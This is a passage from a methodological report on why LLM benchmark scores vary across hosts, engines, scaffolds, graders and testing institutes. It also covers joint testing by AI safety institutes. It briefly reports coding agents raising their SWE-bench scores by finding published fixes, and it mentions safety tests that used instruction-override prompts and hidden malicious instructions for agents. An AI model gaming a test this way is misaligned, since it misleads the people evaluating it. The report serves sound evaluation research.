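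Length limits can also cut replies off before the answer, as in the NetFault-500 example. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the open model GLM-5.2 through several hosting companies on 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. On the hosts with the strictest limits, the model scored at most half as much as a properly run copy. According to Epoch AI, gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond, and some hosts cut replies off below the limit they advertise.

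NetFault-500's limit of 16,000 tokens might be too low for such a model even if every laboratory applied it correctly. Its publisher could run a few verbose models without a limit, set the limit above the length of nearly all their replies, and require laboratories to report how many replies reach it.

### Hosting companies, engines and hardware

Evaluators who can't run a large open model themselves depend on hosting companies, and one wrong setting at the host can lower a model's score by many points. In August 2025, most hosts of gpt-oss-120b had a median score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but Microsoft's Azure had 80.0%. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, quotes Microsoft's explanation that an old version of the inference engine had ignored the setting for high reasoning effort and run every request at medium.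 After Microsoft replaced it, Azure also scored 93.3%.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B. The six that ran the model at lower numerical precision scored 5.5 points below the others on the math test MATH-500. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the Azure repair, because the services may have differed in other ways.

Pape and colleagues' experiment gives a better idea of typical differences, because they kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same. Across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between engines was about 3.3 points, and the widest was 16.6 points, for the DeepSeek model on GSM8K. Besides the repetition penalty, they found that Ollama inserted an extra marker at the start of the prompt, and removing it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 8.3 points. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts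 designed to defeat its safeguards also varied by 8.9 points between engines.

Some variation remains even when the settings match, because computers round numbers. With three significant digits, adding 4 and then another 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, because each sum rounds down. Adding the fours together first gives 1,010. The number of graphics processors (GPUs) and the number of requests they handle at once (the batch size) change the order of the sums. A small rounding difference can then change one word of a model's reasoning, and everything after it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025) found that the number and type of GPUs and the batch size could change a small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%, even with no randomness in the choice of words. It proposes storing the weights in 16 bits and doing all the calculations in 32.

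An evaluator who rents access can't do this, and a fixed temperature of zero is a poor substitute. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight models classify sentences from British political manifestos 100 times each through a service that sends requests to different hosts. Depending on the model, only 26% to 92% of the sentences got the same label every time. When the models ran on the researchers' own hardware, every sentence did. For five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred within individual hosts, so using a single host would not have removed it.

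A better safeguard is to compare the host with a trusted copy of the model before the test. Artificial Analysis runs the official weights itself, publishes the commands, and checks whether each host's score falls within the reference's 95% confidence interval. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro passed. With gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on a tool-use test, against 37% for the reference. Developers can help by publishing scores for hosts to match, as the company behind the Kimi models does. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a set of checks that takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Many of the odd scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings.

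Closed models are harder to study this way. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the nearest versions available through their APIs. The companies generally don't disclose exactly which model each chatbot uses, so a difference in scores could come from the software around the model or from a different model.

### Scaffolds and sandboxes for agents

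Agents' scores vary between runs of the same test. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked. An experiment on agents needs repeated runs to detect effects of that size.

The scaffold can have a larger effect, because it determines which tools the agent has and what instructions it gets. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It recommends using one simple scaffold to compare models, and the leading commercial products to find out what a model can do at its best. A suite could require the simple scaffold for its fixed score and let testers choose another for the elicited score.

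Agents work in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment with limited memory and processing power. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment Anthropic ran after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded its recommended memory even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed tasks to exceed it briefly. In the experiment, engineers ran the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, under six different resource limits.

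Tripling the recommended resources cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limits raised the success rate to 6 points above the strictest setting, because the agent could install large software packages and try memory-intensive methods. In one statistics task, some models start by installing standard data science tools and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before writing any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch. Tight limits therefore favor models that tend to use fewer resources. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points.

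Anthropic recommends that test designers specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the task, chosen so that scores are about the same at both. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended memory met this condition.

Sandboxes also differ in whether an agent can look up a published fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reran two programming tests at Cursor, which sells coding software, after removing the projects' later history and blocking most internet access. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.4 went from leading Opus 4.6 by 2.7 points to trailing it by 0.9. Cursor's own model lost the most on SWE-bench Pro, 20.7 points, so the company had little commercial reason to exaggerate the effect.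 The size of the losses depends on the prompt, because agents looked for answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

### Replacing the grader

A newer model may grade answers more strictly than an older one on criteria such as "shows empathy". Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) saw this in *CARE-MH* when they reran tests of how language models respond to people seeking mental health support. The original graders of one test, MentalChat16K, were no longer available, so newer models graded the same stored replies. On nearly every criterion, GPT-4.1 gave lower marks than GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave lower marks than Gemini Pro. Marks fell most for empathy and active listening and changed less for safety. Comparing a new model's marks from the new grader with an old model's published marks would therefore have underrated the new model.

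Sprigler and colleagues applied the graders and criteria of three benchmarks to the same replies. The three grading methods largely agreed on the best and worst models, but on one group of replies GPT-4o ranked first, second or third depending on the benchmark. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to the criteria. Because the graders and criteria changed together, this comparison can't isolate the graders' effect.

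In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, the grader used in several popular benchmarks. They recommend graders with downloadable weights, which no company can withdraw. In their tests, the open model Gemma 4 31B agreed with human preferences about as often as Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Flash and cost less. They couldn't establish which grader ranks models best because the confidence intervals were very wide.

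An open grader solves the problem of withdrawal, but its verdicts can still depend on the inference engine and settings, so a suite has to specify these for both the grader and the model under test. NetFault-500's rules require a publisher that has to replace its grader to regrade the stored answers. A publisher that does this should also report how the old and new verdicts differ on each criterion.

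### Which effects could reverse a ranking

Leading models are often only a few points apart on public leaderboards. A change to the test that moves every model's score equally doesn't affect the ranking within one laboratory's results, but it can reverse the order of two models if their scores come from different laboratories and only one laboratory made the change.

| What changed | Model and test | Effect on the score | Could it reverse a ranking of leading models? |
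|---|---|---|---|
| Request for reasoning (Aali and colleagues) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MedCalc-Bench | 14.3 points | Yes; GPT-4o overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash on GSM8K |
| Typos and spacing (Romanou and colleagues) | GPT-5, six benchmarks | 9.3 points | Yes, by its size |
| Harness (Hugging Face) | LLaMA 65B, MMLU | 14.9 points | Yes; Falcon-40B overtook LLaMA 65B |
| Repetition penalty (Pape and colleagues) | DeepSeek 7B, GSM8K | 11.7 points | Unknown; small models only |
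| Length limit (Artificial Analysis) | GLM-5.2, Humanity's Last Exam | Loss of half or more | Yes, by its size |
| Ignored reasoning setting (Willison) | gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 13.3 points | Yes, by its size |
| Lower precision (Gao and colleagues) | gpt-oss-120B, MATH-500 | 5.5 points | Yes, if the models are close |
| GPUs and batch size (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*) | DeepSeek 7B | Up to 9% | Unknown; small model only |
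| Scaffold (Epoch AI) | GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11% | Yes, by its size |
| Sandbox resources (Anthropic) | Claude, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | Yes, if the models are close |
| Access to published repairs (Jain) | Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 14.1 points | Yes; GPT-5.4 lost its lead over Opus 4.6 |
| Newer grader (Sprigler and colleagues) | Stored replies, MentalChat16K | Lower on most criteria | Not shown |

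These are among the largest effects in each experiment, so a typical change would have a smaller effect. In Pape and colleagues' study, the models ranked in the same order as with the reference software in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The one reversal involved two models whose scores ended up one question apart.

Many of the largest effects come from mistakes that a laboratory can find in its logs, such as unfinished replies or a setting the host did not apply. Rounding and small differences in memory are harder to eliminate, so a suite's tolerance has to allow for them.

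These experiments don't show how often laboratories differ in these ways. The researchers chose which conditions to compare, often because they already suspected a problem, and two laboratories that follow the same detailed specification would avoid many of the differences. Measuring how common the differences are requires results from separate laboratories, such as joint tests by government institutes or the scores collected in the Every Eval Ever database. Published papers often omit the necessary details. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors ran open models themselves and released no code. Only 36% of those papers named the inference engine.

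## Government institutes testing the same model

Measurement laboratories check one another by measuring the same sample separately and comparing results. Government AI institutes have held at least four joint exercises with a similar aim since 2024, though they often divided the work instead of repeating it. Only the first exercise and a later one between Singapore and South Korea produced published scores from separate institutes on the same test.

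### The 2024 pilot

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise, which took place in October and November 2024. The US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. They used GSM8K, the collection of grade-school math problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short texts, including some that the texts don't answer. The US institute also ran MMMLU, a test in 14 languages, and found that the model did best in English. The institutes knew that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably too easy for the model, but they mainly wanted to learn how to test together. Their technical staff met every week, recorded their settings and tried two software packages, Inspect and Moonshot.

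On GSM8K, all three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples. But the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The institutes then exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to the limit on reply length and the code that extracts the answer. Singapore's updated score was 96.2%, or about 83 more correct answers out of 1,319.

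The UK and US published margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which match the simple formula for the standard error with 1,319 items. The same formula gives 0.8 points for Singapore's first run and 0.5 for its corrected one. The gaps between institutes then look like this:

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Singapore's first run | 6.5 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
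| UK and Singapore's first run | 4.9 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| US and UK | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| UK and Singapore's corrected run | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| US and Singapore's corrected run | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Singapore's first score was much too low to be due to chance. The gap between the US and the UK is borderline significant, but the table's standard error is for runs on different problems. The institutes used the same problems, so the true standard error is almost certainly smaller. The US run missed about 47 problems. If the UK run missed half of those too, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.6 points, and the gap would be about 2.6 standard errors. So a small real difference probably remained after the correction. The UK's different worked examples may have caused it, but the institutes did not test this.

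The three scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points before the correction and 0.9 after it. The first figure better indicates how much institutes differ when they don't consult each other, but three scores are too few to estimate this precisely. If institutes' scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 2 to 21 points.

### Meta's score beside the institutes'

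Meta had reported a GSM8K score of 96.8% for the same model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta also used eight worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, so the main settings are comparable. The institutes did not publish the numerical precision or the host for each of their runs, and either could change a score slightly.

Meta's score is 0.4 points above the US result and 0.6 above Singapore's corrected one, and both gaps are smaller than one standard error. The 90% intervals for both gaps lie within ±2 points, so both results would pass an equivalence test against Meta's score with a 2-point tolerance. The UK result is 2.0 points below Meta's, or 2.6 standard errors, and would fail that test. All three would pass with the 4-point tolerance of the imaginary suite NetFault-500, but nobody had set a tolerance beforehand.

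This is mildly encouraging evidence about developers' scores, but it comes from a very easy case. GSM8K has clear numerical answers, and the institutes could run the model without Meta's help. Meta's score was also public before they started, so an institute had much more reason to look for a mistake if it got 90% than if it got 96%. The comparison also can't rule out contamination, which would have raised all four scores.

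### When institutes choose different prompts

On SQuAD 2.0 the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts, to see how much this changed the results. The scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit to an answer that overlaps with the reference answer:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |
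| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |

The US and UK institutes published error margins of 0.3 and 0.4, so the 9.4-point gap between their scores is about 19 standard errors. Singapore published no margin. If its margin was also about 0.4, its score is about 10 standard errors below the US score and 7 above the UK score.

The US staff spent extra time improving their prompt, so their result is closer to an elicited score, while the UK's is closer to a fixed one. Neither score is wrong, but in a safety test with a threshold of 80, only the US institute would have found the model above it. The comparison can't show which part of the US prompt helped, because the prompt combined the reasoning with the detailed instructions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggested preregistering experiments and reporting a range of scores for different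 prompts.

### Ten languages

In the second exercise, in early 2025, the institutes studied whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full set contained 699 prompts on five subjects: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, nonviolent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. Four hundred of the prompts came from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test.

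Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A language model graded the replies, and each institute's speakers then graded those in their own languages. On average, the human graders judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, especially against attempts to override instructions.

Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. This part of the exercise came closest to a comparison between laboratories, but Vij and colleagues do not give the scores side by side, so readers can't tell how much the environment affected them.

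Human reviewers and the grading model disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. A common reason was that a reply began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. For example, one user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named person was suitable for a DNA test. The tested model listed practical requirements and recommended consulting a lawyer. The grading model accepted the reply because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the details amounted to encouragement.

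In Japan's results for the 400 AILuminate prompts, such mistakes made the two tested models look safer and more alike, though the grading model still ranked them correctly. Human graders rejected 81 replies from one model and 30 from the other. The grading model rejected only 41 and 11 of these same replies. According to the human grades, 80% and 92.5% of the replies were acceptable, a difference of almost 13 points. The grading model's figures were 90% and 97%, a difference of 7.5. The grading model may have been even less accurate than this suggests, because the human graders could see its grades while they worked.

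Institutes working in different languages were also not using quite the same items. One prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting in English but to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds innocent. The correct grade for another item depended on the country. Canada's annotator pointed out that a request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test respect for copyright in Canada, because the copyright there had expired in 2016.

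A laboratory that wanted to repeat the exercise might not know which model to download. Vij and colleagues describe both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, but the versions of Mistral Large with public weights have 123 billion.

The exercise also covered cybersecurity. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a French benchmark with 13,000 prompts. It made ten attempts at each, and other members then studied the transcripts. This gave several institutes a say in interpreting the results, but there was only one set of scores.

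### Agents, and people who grade differently

The third exercise, in 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and ran its main tests. France and Kenya contributed tasks, and institutes translated the material into eight languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two unnamed agents on 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were ordinary requests that led the agent to a file or website with a hidden malicious instruction, or that required care, such as leaving out a password when posting text from a file.

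The larger agent behaved safely in 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in 23%. A pass could also require finishing a harmless task, so these figures reflect skill as well as safety. Canada's team noticed that the agents sometimes did less harm in Farsi because they couldn't operate the tools.

Singapore ran the English tests once, but the sections from Australia and Japan give different pass rates for them. The differences therefore presumably come from how people graded the same transcripts. The percentages and the number of tasks of each type give the number of passes:

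| Tasks in English | Number | Larger agent: Australia / Japan | Smaller agent: Australia / Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, malicious request | 64 | 36 / 37 | 28 / 28 |
| Leak, malicious request | 29 | 10 / 9 | 3 / 3 |
| Fraud, hidden instruction | 13 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 |
| Leak, hidden instruction | 25 | 21 / 21 | 1 / 1 |
| Leak, ordinary request | 25 | 18 / 17 | 3 / 7 |
| All tasks | 156 | 89 / 88 | 38 / 41 |

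The totals differ by at most two percentage points, which is good agreement on such subjective material. But on ordinary requests to the smaller agent, one section gives 12% and the other 28%. Australia attributed most of these failures to tools that didn't finish running, and unfinished tasks are often hard to classify. The counts may also understate the disagreement, because opposite verdicts on different tasks cancel out.

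Grading models did much worse than this. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that the two the institutes tried disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. They were usually, but not always, too lenient. In Japan's analysis of the English results, people passed the larger agent on 21 of the 25 leak tasks with a hidden instruction, while a grading model passed it on only 7. On ordinary requests to the smaller agent, people passed it on 7 of 25, while the grading model passed it on 18. Errors in opposite directions can offset each other, so an overall pass rate can look reasonable despite them.

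In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They began with baseline runs to make sure their set-ups were consistent, then each varied different settings. Seah and colleagues pooled the results, so the baselines don't show how closely the three institutes agreed.

The transcripts revealed faults that comparing scores would not have shown. The instructions for one InterCode task were to read a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and four of the ten attempts failed because of the wrong name. A keyword search found signs of test environment faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

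A joint analysis by several institutes mixes up two models in its list of key findings. The detailed results show that a higher temperature lowered the scores of "Model E" but not those of "Model F", while the list reverses the two. UK AISI repeats the reversed version on its website. Readers can spot the error only because the same document includes the underlying results.

### Singapore and South Korea: the same scenarios, separate software

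The closest the institutes have come to an independent replication is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026). The Singapore and Korean institutes each wrote six scenarios in which an agent handles sensitive information during routine work. In one, the agent schedules a meeting with another company and emails a summary of the previous meeting. The notes mention that the agent's own company is considering suing the other company, which the agent must tell colleagues but not the other company.

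Each institute then built its own software and ran all 12 scenarios ten times with each of three unnamed agents, a total of 720 runs. The institutes agreed on the scenarios, the criteria, the grading model and the model that played the user. They differed in how the agent talked to the simulated user, in some of the tools, and in the limit on the length of a run. The table shows percentages, with Singapore's result first and Korea's second:

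| Scenarios | Agent | Correctness criteria met | Safety criteria met | Runs fully correct and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 80.0 / 82.5 | 85.2 / 87.7 | 16.7 / 15.0 |
| Singapore's | B | 91.3 / 85.6 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 58.3 / 35.0 |
| Singapore's | C | 80.0 / 82.2 | 86.9 / 82.4 | 23.3 / 26.7 |
| Korea's | A | 86.4 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 83.8 | 21.4 / 20.0 |
| Korea's | B | 93.5 / 84.5 | 92.7 / 91.2 | 36.4 / 31.7 |
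| Korea's | C | 89.8 / 74.2 | 84.6 / 80.2 | 19.2 / 18.3 |

(For Agent A's safety in Singapore's runs of its own scenarios, Baek and colleagues print 80.0%, but their counts of 242 out of 284 give 85.2%.)

The two institutes' safety results are within five points in every row. Both institutes found that Agent B met the most safety criteria in both sets of scenarios. In one scenario, a pushy customer demands the names and prices of a company's suppliers. Agents A and C almost always completed this task but often revealed protected information, while Agent B met every safety criterion in both institutes' runs.

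The proportion of runs that met every criterion was also similar in five of the six rows. The exception was Agent B on Singapore's scenarios, with 35 perfect runs out of 60 in Singapore and 21 in Korea. That gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The true rates in the other five rows could still differ, because with about 60 runs on each side the standard error of a gap is around 7 to 9 points. The three agents ranked in the same order on this measure at both institutes for both sets of scenarios.

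The two institutes agreed less on correctness. On Korea's scenarios, Singapore ranked Agent B first and Agent A last, while Korea ranked Agent A first. Part of the difference may come from how Singapore scored unfinished runs. Its software stopped 17 runs on these scenarios at the step limit, and the institute left them out of the scores. None of Korea's runs ended this way. If Singapore had counted its unfinished runs as meeting no correctness criteria, Agent C would have fallen from 89.8% to 79.0%, much closer to Korea's 74.2%. But Agent A would have fallen to 81.3%, further from Korea's 90.2%, so the treatment of unfinished runs can't explain the whole difference.

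The institutes excluded safety criteria that they could not judge. If an agent never sent an email, for example, they could not tell whether it would have leaked anything in it, so they marked the criterion "not applicable". For Agent C on Korea's scenarios, this excluded 19.1% of the safety criteria in Korea's tests and 2.5% in Singapore's, so the similar safety scores came from somewhat different sets of criteria.

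The simulated user also introduced variation. In a flight-booking scenario, one agent couldn't confirm its booking and asked the user for the details. The model playing the user invented a flight and a confirmation number, which the agent then used. Two laboratories can get different conversations even if they give the same model the same instructions for playing the user.

Grading was much more consistent than in the third exercise. People reviewed a tenth of the runs and agreed with the grading model on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. These figures look better partly because each run has many criteria. When whole runs are counted, which is closer to the third exercise's method, people and the grading model disagreed on 8.3% of Singapore's runs, still far below the third exercise's 23% or 28%. Baek and colleagues attribute the improvement to their narrow yes-or-no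 criteria, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software) instead of whether it contained "sensitive information". The tasks and grading models had also changed, so the criteria may not explain all of the improvement.

### The cost in staff time

There are no published figures for the hours the institutes spent, but the workload allows a rough estimate. Vij and colleagues list 46 contributors to the language exercise, and Seah and colleagues list 70 for the agent exercise. In the language exercise, about 6,700 prompts went to two models, producing about 13,400 replies for people to grade. At two minutes per reply, grading would take about 450 hours, before any translation or discussion. The agent exercise produced about 2,800 transcripts, each much longer than a chatbot's reply. At ten minutes each, grading them would take about 470 hours. Translators also had to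 keep about 1,000 translated tools consistent with the tasks that used them, because an agent could fail if a name in the task no longer matched the name in the tool.

Agreeing on the set-up in advance saves some of this work. For the cybersecurity tests in the second exercise, the institutes agreed on the prompts and software at the start, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes says this made the review faster than in the pilot. Agreeing in advance also makes the tests less independent. The institutes in the pilot found the faulty length limit because they had set up their tests differently, and Korea's results are informative because its institute wrote its own software. A sensible compromise is to agree on a written protocol and log format but let each institute write its own code. Singapore and Korea came close to this, and they needed people to check only a tenth of the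 transcripts.

### Few laboratories and no blind rounds

No published comparison had more than three institutes running the same test separately. The models tested were also old or unnamed. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024. Current models reason at much greater length and work for hours as agents, so there are more settings that two laboratories can get wrong.

The institutes also cooperated closely, sharing code and discussing results, and had no commercial interest in a high score. In a blind round, a coordinator would send every laboratory the same protocol and collect each one's item-by-item scores before any laboratory saw another's results. The laboratories could look for mistakes afterwards, but the coordinator would publish both the original and the corrected results.

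No developer has taken part in a joint exercise on these terms. Meta could have done so in the pilot by rerunning 1,319 math problems and sending its answers to a coordinator. The developer of a closed model would also have to give the institutes access to the exact version it was testing.

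## Developers' reported scores compared with independent scores

Without a joint exercise that includes developers, most evidence about their accuracy comes from comparing a developer's published score for a model with an outsider's published score for the same model on the same benchmark. For example, Meta's GSM8K score for Llama 3.1 was at most two points above three institutes' final results.

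Developers' scores are easy to pair with independent scores for the same model, but nobody controlled the test settings. The two scores can differ because the tests used different model versions, computing budgets, tools or questions, or because the developer exaggerated, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. PhD experts get 65% of them right, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. For each of eight developers, Epoch chose the best-performing model it had tested among leading models released between 2023 and 2025. It then looked up the score the developer had reported in its paper, blog post or documentation.

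| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score (standard error) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 (2.2) | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 (3.2) | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 (3.2) | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 (2.8) | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 (2.0) | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 (2.6) | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 (2.7) | 0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 (2.7) | −2.7 |

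Every gap between the developer's score and Epoch's is under three points. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed, which leaves seven comparisons with a developer's own score. The developer's score is higher in six of them, and developers' scores are 1.1 points higher on average across all seven. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that developers' scores run slightly high.

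Epoch divided each gap by its standard error and found no significant difference for any model. That test is too lenient to show that the scores match. The gap for Claude Opus 4.1 would have had to exceed six points to count as significant. Most of the standard error also comes from the choice of questions, even though both testers used the same ones.

A stricter check is possible for GPT-5. For a model that scores 84.5%, one run through 198 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 points, while Epoch reports 2.2. If Epoch ran the model 16 times, as it does with most models on this benchmark, the difference implies that single-run scores on the same questions have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Assuming OpenAI ran the test once, the 90% interval for the gap between the two scores is roughly −1.1 to 3.5 points. The scores therefore match within the four-point tolerance of the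 imaginary suite NetFault-500, but not within three points, because the interval extends to 3.5.

A US government evaluation of a Chinese model includes a third GPQA score for two of these models, 86.9% for GPT-5 and 72.6% for DeepSeek R1 (CAISI, 2025). OpenAI's reported 85.7% for GPT-5 is exactly halfway between the two independent scores, and DeepSeek's reported 71.5% for R1 is below both.

Epoch AI's conclusion that systematic overestimation is rare applies to one benchmark and one model per developer. The comparison used Opus 4.1 as Anthropic's model, so it left out at least one large gap. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch averaged 55% over 16 runs, with an error of three points. That model would have failed Epoch's significance test. Epoch thinks the settings differed, but it couldn't find the cause because developers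 often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

Developers and independent testers can also easily get similar scores on GPQA, because the answers are single letters, the questions need no tools, and a run is short enough to repeat many times.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems that Epoch AI created and mostly keeps private. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in a livestream that existing models solved less than 2% of the problems and that the company's new o3 model could solve over 25%. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch tested the released version and published a score of about 10% on April 18, 2025.

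Chance can't explain a gap of 15 points. If both tests had about 300 problems, the standard error of the gap would be about three points. The published accounts identify several differences between the tests:

- **Computing.** Chen said the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* describes the 25% as probably an upper bound, from a version with more computing behind it than the one OpenAI launched.
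- **Problems.** Epoch used a newer release of FrontierMath.
- **Model and set-up.** Epoch said its set-up probably differed from OpenAI's. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent, independent test says try 10*, also mentions the version of o3 as a possible cause.

Nobody has published a run that changes one of these at a time, so the 15 points can't be divided among them.

The results OpenAI published in December included a lower score that matches Epoch's, so the evidence doesn't support accusing it of lying. But Chen announced the higher score, which came from a system that customers could not use when o3 was released four months later. That score would have badly misled someone choosing a model for mathematical work, even if OpenAI measured it correctly.

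OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems is a separate concern. Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions and owned them. OpenAI could see all the questions and solutions except for 50 that Epoch held back. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had many of them before it announced o3, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

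Comparing the 25% and 10% scores doesn't show whether OpenAI kept to the agreement, because training on the problems could have raised both. Comparing scores on the 50 held-back problems with scores on the others would be a better check, but still a weak one. A score of 10% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the comparison would detect only a large advantage on the other problems.

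### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

Differences in model version are easier to rule out when anyone can download the model. CAISI, the US institute, has tested several such models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. DeepSeek's own scores come from its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Moonshot's come from NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* and a copy of Moonshot's model description on Hugging Face.

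| Model | Benchmark | Developer | CAISI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | 90.1 | 90 | About 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 74 | About 7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | GPQA | 84.5 | 83.8 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | MMLU-Pro | 84.6 | 89.3 | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | 71.3 | 56.2 | 15.1 |

The GPQA scores agree closely, but CAISI's (2026) score for DeepSeek V4 is not fully independent, because CAISI used DeepSeek's own score to check that it was running the model correctly.

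CAISI's GPQA score also makes the gap on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, more informative, because it suggests that CAISI did not accidentally switch off the model's reasoning. In DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro with reasoning switched off scored 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as in CAISI's test. But it scored only about 73% on GPQA with that setting, and CAISI measured 90%.

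CAISI says that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. It used the simple agent built into Inspect and allowed 500,000 tokens per task, weighted by token type. These choices should lower every model's score. DeepSeek's report lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8%, and CAISI measured 79%, about two points lower. CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4 was about seven points lower than DeepSeek's. As a result, V4 trails Opus 4.6 by five points in CAISI's table, though the two are nearly tied in DeepSeek's.

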